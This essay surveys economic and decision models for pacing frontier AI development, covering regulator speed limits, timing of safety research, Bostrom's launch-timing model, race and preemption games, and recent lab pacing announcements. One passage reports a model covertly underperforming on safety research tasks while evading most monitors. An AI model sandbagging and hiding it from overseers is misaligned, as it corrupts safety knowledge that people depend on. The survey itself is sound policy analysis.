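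The example's payoffs show how this happens. Suppose the probability of danger is 55 percent, so the firm doesn't build the technology. It then runs a harmless test that catches one in three dangerous systems. The test detects no danger, the probability falls to 45 percent, and the firm goes ahead. Society now expects to lose 0.8 a year for each level, when it would have lost nothing without the test. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that weak optimism arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, because there is usually no disaster to report. They direct the point at OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has argued that gradual release and experience are the best way to make AI safe. Gradual release can still be the right policy, as the cap of 2 shows, but somebody other than the firm has to decide when the experience is good enough.

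### Time to repair the harm, and the 2023 pause

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model, the only benefit of going slowly is learning. In an extension, a dangerous technology may also become safe over time, because researchers find a technical remedy or legislators write the rules it needs. The chance of this is no higher when the technology is used at larger scale, and may be lower. Waiting then has two benefits, and the regulator's best plan changes, usually toward more patience early on. Both theorems still hold for the speed limit based on the new plan. But the extension cannot show how much anyone should spend on making the technology safe, because the chance of success depends only on the technology's scale and the date.

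Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for limits, but they think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They add that society may still be some distance from needing any policy.

Hindsight is weak evidence here because a bad choice can turn out well, as level 10 in the first year of the example does seven times in ten. Three years without a catastrophe also produce only weak optimism if the danger begins at a level that no one has reached. Their point about learning is stronger, because a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have postponed what people have since learned from stronger models. A speed limit that allowed slow growth would have postponed less of that learning.

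### What the regulator has to see

The regulator can impose the speed limit without knowing the firm's private test results, beliefs or appetite for risk, but she must be able to observe the technology's level as it changes and stop a firm at the cap. In the model, the level is a single number that everyone can see. For AI, it could be the computing power used in training, the number of users, or a score on tests of dangerous abilities, and a firm could hold one of these steady while another rises. A limit on users would also fail to cover an AI system that a company uses only internally.

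She also needs her own estimate of how likely and how bad the danger is, because the cap comes from her plan. The theorems protect her against mistakes about the firm but not about the technology. In the example, she would set no cap if she put the probability of danger at 10 percent.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to see the results of use. Suppose the year at level 2 reveals the truth only to the firm, while she still has her 25 percent chance of learning it by waiting. Even if the firm would stop after bad results, its wish to go on to level 10 would not show her that the results were good, because a firm that had learned nothing would also want to go on. Her best guaranteed policy is then a cap of zero in the first year, which is worth 1.6 instead of 4.3. Access to the results is therefore worth 2.7 to society, and with it she would also let the firm start a year earlier. Guerreiro,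 Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, warn that testing and approval on a global scale would take large public investment in computing and expertise.

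## Safety research now or with stronger models

A limit on the speed of AI development gives safety researchers more time, but it doesn't settle how much research to do or when. Researchers who start now have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like. Waiting would let them study those systems directly, and perhaps use them as assistants, but may leave only months to finish the work.

### Early work on a distant problem

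In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called the main drawback of early work "nearsightedness". (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safe and then find that another danger was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

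Other work is worth more if it comes early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, trained people have longer to use their skills, and an hour of recruiting may produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in stages, though Ord was unsure how many years that requires. He advised spending the next decade mostly on setting priorities and building the field, and leaving most direct research for later. He made an exception for research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics. He assumed there was plenty of time because the experts in the survey he used gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050.

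Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that the deadline is itself uncertain. If AI comes early, only the people already working on safety can do anything about it, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work that goes into it. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the total. Let $S$ be the scenario in which AI comes within 20 years and $L$ the one in which it takes 20 to 70. The relative value of extra work on the two is

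$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the scenario and $n$ measures how relevant today's work will be to it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates for the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so direct work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable even though its probability was less than a quarter as high.

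A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 percent increase in work today is still a 1 percent increase when AI arrives. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of work already done on the two problems, which has a median of 3. The result is 0.66, which favors the later scenario. Both results depend heavily on the answers used. In the first model, the lowest answers to all three questions would give a ratio of 0.12, and the highest would give 153.

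Forecasts have since become much shorter. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reproduces a graph in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell, within five years, from about 50 years away to about 5. If AI within 20 years is now as likely as AI later, and Cotton-Barratt's other ratios have not changed, direct work on the early scenario is worth 15 times as much as work on the later one, and even the second model favors it by three to one. But the other ratios have probably changed too, because far more people now work on the early scenario.

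Ord's 80 percent range for AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He rejects waiting for the uncertainty to end, because he expects it to last until the events happen, when only crude responses will be possible. But he also suspects that AI safety professionals may already bet too heavily on an early date. A new research field or a generation of trained students would be very valuable if such AI takes ten years or more to arrive.

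Donors face the same choice with money, which can grow while they wait. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the funds of donors in the effective altruism movement grew by roughly 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. Growth that fast favors saving, but the paper's subtitle recommends spending more now. Saved money can also be lost. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper names, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

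### Rules for pacing the leading companies

Stronger models will help safety research only if there is time to use them before they cause harm. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from a forecasting group, proposes four ways for the American government to make that time:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all of a company's computing power serving customers
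- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a cap on the existential risk that each company creates, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

Under the second rule, companies would have to publish nearly all of their safety research. A regulator can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors will get the results.

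The AI Futures Project prefers the cap on risk, if competent assessors exist, because a cap rewards anything that makes AI safer, not just slower development. The project also admits that a cap of 1 percent a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

### A stock of safety knowledge

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans who modeled learning by use), examines these rules in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A lab divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability $F$ rises from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge $S$, which also protects against later models. In the numerical scenario,

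$$\dot F = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}, \qquad \dot S = a\,\sigma\,y(s), \qquad \lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$K$ is the lab's computing power, and $x$ and $s$ are the shares of it that go to capability and safety research. The factor $\phi$ grows with capability because better models speed up research on their successors. The function $y$ rises with the safety share, but with diminishing returns. The productivity of safety research, $a$, is unknown. The hazard $\lambda$ is the chance per month of losing control of AI for good, given that it has not happened yet.

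The hazard has two parts. State hazard, $h(F)$, is the danger of running a model of a given capability, and it accumulates while the model runs. Step hazard, $k(F)\dot F$, is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and its total depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slower development therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing the total step hazard, unless safety knowledge grows in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, the minimum shares of computing power raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

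The important inputs are estimates rather than measurements, and most come from the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and offers them only as an example.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time from $F=0$ to $F=1$ at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Catastrophe risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Catastrophe risk with a cap on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
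| Longest acceptable delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of a rival's catch-up time |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Shares at full speed | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard that a month of ordinary safety research removes | 8.3% | Gan's fit to the 40% figure |

To get the last number, Gan treats the cap on risk as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the risk to fall from 75 to 40 percent. This "fitted productivity" is $a=1$.

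### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a limit on delay. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it that far takes $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$ units of knowledge. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual and need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fit implies, no policy can meet both limits.

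That margin depends on the 40 percent figure. If the AI Futures Project had written 60 percent, the same fit would give a monthly reduction of 3.6 percent instead of 8.3 percent. The minimum learning time would then be about 31.5 months, and the lab could not keep both promises even at the fitted productivity.

Gan's policy for keeping both is "learn-then-replay". For 12 months the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and leaves capability unchanged. Then it develops its models along the original full-speed path, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, this takes only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety research. Unlike in learn-then-act, "learning" here means producing safety knowledge, not finding out whether the danger is real. The regulator commits to the plan without knowing how productive the research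 is.

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Catastrophe risk at fitted productivity | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan's headline comparison for the first policy is a risk of 8 percent against 75 percent at full speed. The two figures assume different productivity, 0.69 for the 8 percent and the higher fitted value for the 75 percent. At 0.69, the model's equations give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed. The low risk also comes from the policy rather than the ceiling, since a lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

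The 13 percent loss of service value is an average over five years, and most of that value comes near the end, when computing power is greatest. Under the first policy, customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan assumes that computing power still doubles every six months, but a company with no customers would need someone else to pay for that growth. If its computing power stopped growing, the replay would again take half of the total and leave much less for safety.

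### When a later pause protects more

Safety research is worth doing early if what it teaches still applies to later models. Suppose a lab stops advancing for a short time and then resumes the same path. Each month of the pause reduces the total hazard by about

$$mA - w.$$

Here $m$ is the knowledge gained per month, $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of operating the current model. At the start, with the usual safety share, the expression equals $0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.0024 \approx 0.117$. It becomes negative after 15.9 months, because by then the current model is dangerous and little of the later hazard is left to prevent.

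Waiting may help because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because new knowledge may apply better to the final models than old knowledge. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research is used for safety research instead. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

| Research productivity with the final model | Early knowledge that still applies to the final model | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
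|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In this scenario, whether the lab pauses matters far more than when. A pause at either date lowers the risk by more than 40 points. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both advantages are present, and even then it lowers the risk by 3 points.

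A strict limit on monthly hazard can still determine when a pause has to start. With the assumptions in the last row, no 12-month pause of this kind can keep the hazard below 0.0492. If the limit is 0.15, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little useful knowledge for the final models, and a later one begins after the lab has broken the limit.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, says that slowing down matters most late in the process, when speed is most dangerous and AI systems can help with the research. Gan's model includes the help from AI systems but leaves out the danger of speed, because it assumes that a given step carries the same hazard whether the lab takes it in a week or a year. If taking a step faster makes it more dangerous, for example because testers have less time to notice a surprise, the model undervalues slowing down late.

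### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he weighs those dangers against the deaths that such an AI might prevent. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

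His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when the risk of failure $x$ satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

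Allowing a delay changes the answer considerably. Suppose safety work reduces the risk $p$ at a constant proportional rate $c$ per year. With Bostrom's two life expectancies, and no discounting, the best time to launch is when

$$1 + 1400\,c\,p = 35\,(1-p).$$

The left side is the gain from another year of waiting, which consists of a year of ordinary life and a better chance of the 1,400 years. The right side is the loss from the one-in-40 chance of dying before the launch. Solving for $p$ gives the following delays:

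| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds that the wait is often longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. With fast progress, the launch is soon safe enough. Waiting for slow progress is pointless unless the initial risk is extreme. In his versions of the model, discounting future years at 3 percent moves the best launch date later, while giving more weight to worse-off people moves it earlier.

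Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers work with weaker ones and make moderate progress. Once they have the dangerous system, they can probe it, change it and use it as an assistant. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore begins when the system is ready and lasts a few months to a few years. In some, speeding up beforehand is also worthwhile, because it brings the productive period sooner, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom assumes this sequence of fast and slow periods, so the model isn't evidence that safety research will follow it.

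Bostrom and Gan also disagree about the danger of pausing with a powerful system in the laboratory. In Bostrom's main models, the danger from AI comes at launch, and people who wait face only ordinary mortality. In Gan's scenario, a lab that raced to the final model and then paused for a month would face a more than 40 percent chance of catastrophe during that month. A late pause is therefore a good plan only if the lab can contain the system while studying it.

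Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system with risk $r$ fails a test with probability $r$. The average risk is 50 percent before testing. One pass lowers it to about 20 percent and a second to about 12, even without counting improvements to the system. Under the model's best policy, the people in charge launch early if the system keeps passing and continue the work if it keeps failing, so testing helps only if they respond to the results.

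Bostrom doesn't present his calculations as a recommendation to governments, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Development may move to secret or military programs. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends.

### Whose lives count

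Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and measures those interests mainly by the length and quality of their lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to both restrictions. He argues that people also care about future generations, and he doubts that many would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone's death in return for a thousand-year life. He adds that such a gamble should require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom leaves out.

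Critics in an online forum argued that the choice of moral view determines the answer before any modeling is done. Others thought Bostrom had neglected outcomes worse than death and alternatives such as slowing aging with medicine developed without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole, but thinks it worth studying as one part of a more plausible position. His earlier papers had worked out what follows from counting all future people. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. He agreed that better anti-aging medicine would justify a longer delay.

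The moral assumption makes a large difference to how long to wait. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that other causes have a 0.1 percent chance per year of ending it. Under a rule that Bostrom cites from earlier work, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk by no more than the other dangers add. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this means waiting about 38 years, until the risk is below 1 percent, compared with 9 years and a risk of 19 percent under Bostrom's assumptions. His reply is fair as a defense of studying the question, but someone who cares about later generations has no reason to adopt the short delays. The argument for doing some safety research with the real system depends on how much more productive that research would be, not on whose lives count.

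### Whether stronger models do better safety research

There is now some evidence about that productivity. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an article on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on ten measurable faults in small models, including deception. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

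Both studies gave the models a score to improve. Choosing which problem to work on is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, and even the best model agreed with expert judgments less often than people did. Newer models did no better in a later rerun. The evidence so far suggests that stronger models are much better at solving well-defined problems but little better at deciding which problems matter, the judgment that Ord's nearsightedness impairs.

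That limits the case for waiting. If AI makes the measurable part of safety research ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the measurable part must be about 74 percent of the work for research as a whole to become three times as productive. If it is only half the work, the whole becomes 1.8 times as productive. In Gan's table, even a threefold increase gave no reason to wait unless much of the earlier knowledge also stopped applying.

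The models may also perform below their ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on tasks presented as safety research and didn't tell the researchers. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance, and an earlier model had shown almost no such gap. A lab that relied on such a model could overestimate its own safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario, a hidden shortfall of a third in research productivity would be enough to make the first learn-then-replay policy miss its ceiling. Using stronger models for safety research therefore requires earlier work on how to check their output.

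### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has begun a small, voluntary form of pacing. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capability research so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced at the end of November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

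Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from superintelligence, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the announcement but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

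The group's forecasters estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, presumably largely because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The delay may still be more valuable than 2 to 3 extra days, depending on what Anthropic's researchers and computers do during the six weeks. At Gan's fitted productivity, moving all of a lab's capability computing to safety research for six weeks would remove about 23 percent of the later hazard, compared with less than 1 percent for two or three more days of safety research at the usual rate.

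## When rivals remove the option to wait

While Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks, its competitors can catch up. Most of the economic models discussed so far have a single decision maker, who can postpone a choice and still have it available later. If a rival can take the opportunity in the meantime, waiting may have little or no value.

### Two firms and one factory

In an earlier example, a factory costs 100 and will be worth 150 or 70 next year, with equal odds. A firm with no competitors expects to gain 10 by building now and 25 by waiting. Suppose instead that two firms can build the factory, that the market has room for only one, and that a coin toss decides who gets it if both try at once. One firm's expected gain is then:

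| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 12.5 | 0 |
| Firm builds now | 10 | 5 |

A firm that trusts its rival to wait should also wait. But if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will build now, it should build now too, and the rival can reason the same way. Economists call it preemption when a firm moves early so that a rival cannot move first.

In this case, each firm builds now only if it expects the other to. If the factory's low value is 80 instead of 70, building now is worth 15 if the rival waits and 7.5 if the rival builds, while waiting is still worth 12.5 and 0 respectively. Each firm then builds now whatever it expects the other to do. They end up with 7.5 each, although they would have had 12.5 each if both had waited.

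Rivalry can also make firms wait longer than a lone firm would. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes two firms that can each pay to start research toward the same patent. The first to start may still lose, because nobody knows when either project will succeed. Starting also gives the other firm a reason to hurry, so each may hold back to avoid setting off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints near the end.

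The table applies Weeds's formulas to a patent whose value has no trend, using a discount rate of 4 percent. An active project has a 5 percent chance of success per year and breaks even when the patent is worth 1.8 times the project's cost.

| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | A lone firm starts at | The first of two rivals starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times the cost | 2.2 times the cost |
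| 60% | 11.4 times the cost | 17.8 times the cost |

Preemption destroys most of the value of waiting at 20 percent volatility, but at 60 percent waiting is so valuable that both firms can delay. They could still race to invest early at 60 percent, but Weeds thinks joint delay is more likely because it leaves both firms better off.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how competing firms deploy AI. Firms may deploy too early because the first to enter gets a larger share of the market, or hold back so that a rival with similar technology discovers whether it is safe. As the probability of danger rises, firms stop racing and instead deploy less than would maximize their joint profit. When the probability is high enough, no firm deploys, which is also what the firms would choose together. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent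 further harm.

### Why the cost of catastrophe drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all human mental work. If it fails, it ruins both. The expected payoffs of the leader, who deploys first, and the follower are

$$L = (1-S)\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

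$V$ is the value of AGI, $\pi$ the probability that it is safe, and $S$ the follower's share of the value. $D$ is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, and $I$ is what the leader pays to deploy. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it disappears from the difference between them:

$$L - F = (1-2S)\,\pi V - I.$$

A player who expects the rival to deploy in any case should therefore go first if $V$ is above $I/[(1-2S)\pi]$, however large $D$ is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

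Suppose the winner takes everything ($S=0$), AGI is safe with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 200.

| What must be true | Formula | AGI must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | $I/\pi$ | 12.5 |
| The leader expects a net gain | $[I+(1-\pi)D]/\pi$ | 62.5 |
| The two players together expect a net gain | $[I+2(1-\pi)D]/\pi$ | 112.5 |

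Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each prefers to lead, although neither would lose anything if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe causes ten times the loss, the upper end of the region rises to 512.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5.

Tan argues that a smaller AI disaster, which some people expect to frighten the competitors into cooperating, would mainly raise their estimate of $D$, and $D$ doesn't affect the comparison. The disaster could also lower their estimate of $\pi$, which would matter. But even if they came to think AGI safe with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, the lower threshold would only rise to 25, and they would still race for an AGI worth 50.

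A warning can even speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer. Each side then has an additional reason to lead, worth $D$ times the difference between the probabilities it assigns to the two systems being safe. In the example, a difference of 5 percentage points is worth 10, which offsets the whole cost of deployment.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The catastrophe drops out only because each player takes it for granted that the rival will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability $q$ if this player waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys. With $S=0$, going first is then better only if

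$$q > 1 - \frac{\pi V - I}{(1-\pi)D}.$$

For an AGI worth 50, $q$ must be above 25 percent when $D$ is 200 and above 92.5 percent when $D$ is 2,000. The size of the disaster matters again once the rival might hold back. Players in the suicide region are therefore like the firms in the first factory example. Each races if it fears the other will race, but both can wait if each is confident enough that the other will wait.

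A 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that the report describes players before a race has begun, and that once a race is under way, each should expect the other to accelerate. That may be true today, but it is an assumption about the rival's behavior that better information could change.

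Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to race. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the lower threshold doubles to 25. If the follower gets about 44 percent, it rises to 112.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two players jointly. With an equal split, neither player would give anything up to go first, however safe AGI was. Tan considers some excess delay a useful buffer because nobody knows the real values of $D$ and $\pi$.

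Tan also assumes that a catastrophe harms both countries equally, but the result holds without this assumption. If one country would lose 300 and the other 100 regardless of which deployed, the loss would still cancel out of each country's comparison. The loss matters only if a country loses more from its own failure than from its rival's. If those losses are 200 and 150 respectively, the lower threshold rises from 12.5 to 25. Such a difference is plausible for an accident that mainly harms the developer's own country, but not for human extinction.

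Private liability is a deliberate way to create such a difference. If the leader must pay a penalty of 200 after a failure, the lower threshold rises to 62.5, and with a penalty of 400 it rises to 112.5. The penalty of 400 is twice $D$ because the leader has to take account of both players' losses. Both thresholds are above 50, so either penalty would remove the reason to rush out an AGI worth 50.

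Nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit could be much smaller than Tan's formula implies, because the formula is for a penalty due only after a failure. In the example, a certain loss of 80 deters as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 400. A government can impose this scheme on companies, but no higher authority can impose it on two countries racing each other.

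### Standards, delays, pledges and taxes

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares four policies for slowing a race between two companies. Each company's model becomes better and safer with development time, but the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. Companies ignore the harm to society, so they release far too early. In Qi's numerical example:

| Policy | Release time | Social welfare |
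|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |
| Credible voluntary commitment | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Mandatory delay after announcement | 0.38 | −1.144 |

The tax makes companies account for the harm but doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so they still hurry. A standard makes early release impossible and can therefore produce the best outcome. The commitment does almost as well, but only because Qi assumes that others can observe and punish a breach.

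Qi concludes that a mandatory delay makes matters worse, but the equations in the paper's appendix suggest only that it would be useless. The policy requires companies to freeze a model when they announce it, then wait before releasing it. Qi argues that they will announce earlier by the length of the delay and release a worse model on the original date. In the equations, however, the delay reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same factor, so companies announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same model comes out later. Welfare in the example would then be about −0.58, almost the same as with no policy.

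The advantage of standards also depends on the assumption that a more developed AI model is safer. If the danger comes from capability itself, as in Li Gan's model, regulators need a standard for safety, which is harder to measure than quality. Qi notes that the European Union has already struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act.

Qi also finds that companies release earlier when there are more competitors. In another model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more resources can improve safety when there are few developers, because they can then work on both safety and capabilities.

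### Restraint in climate policy and in a race

A country that cuts its emissions pays most of the cost, while every country shares the benefit. Suppose a cut costs one country 6 and saves that country and one other 4 each. The first country loses 2 by acting alone, but the two together gain 2. If damage rises in proportion to total emissions, this joint gain is the same whatever the other country does, unless the cut merely moves polluting industry abroad.

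In Tan's race, one player's restraint may achieve nothing. If AGI is worth 50, a player who steps aside raises their own expected loss from 10 to 40, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 20 percent because the rival deploys instead. With the climate, one country's restraint does reduce the shared damage, because each country's emissions add to it. A country can also still cut its emissions later if another country burns coal first. The main obstacle to climate action is that each country would like the others to pay, whereas in an AGI race each player fears that the other will win.

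A company can take some kinds of early action on AI without giving up its lead. Suppose safety research that both players can use raises $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.9. Each player's expected loss from catastrophe falls from 40 to 20, and deploying an AGI worth 50 now brings the leader an expected gain of 15. The research doesn't slow the race, and it even lowers the first threshold slightly, to 11.1. If one player kept the research secret, it would have a 10-point safety advantage and a strong reason to deploy first.

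Verification can help companies wait by showing each one what the others are doing. Knowing that a rival is far behind, or is keeping a promise, lowers $q$. But Tan warns that verification can have the opposite effect near the end of a race, when a company that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

Verification can also reveal secrets that help competitors. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Outside evaluators can therefore check a company without giving away its lead, but its rivals then have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

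Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing less sensitive figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

A unilateral pause is different because the leading company can stay ahead only until its rival catches up, which is the reason for Li Gan's 12-month limit. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safety measures fell behind capabilities. According to Qi, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued.

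### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If several companies accept the same limit, each can wait without falling behind the others. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on November 30. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would change over time, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

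This is an act-then-learn policy, similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but the companies would set the limit themselves. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That would be fair if the limit rose whenever a competitor approached it, but it is too dismissive if the limit rises only after companies have shown that they can control stronger systems.

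Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's figures and supported shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Companies can change their measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

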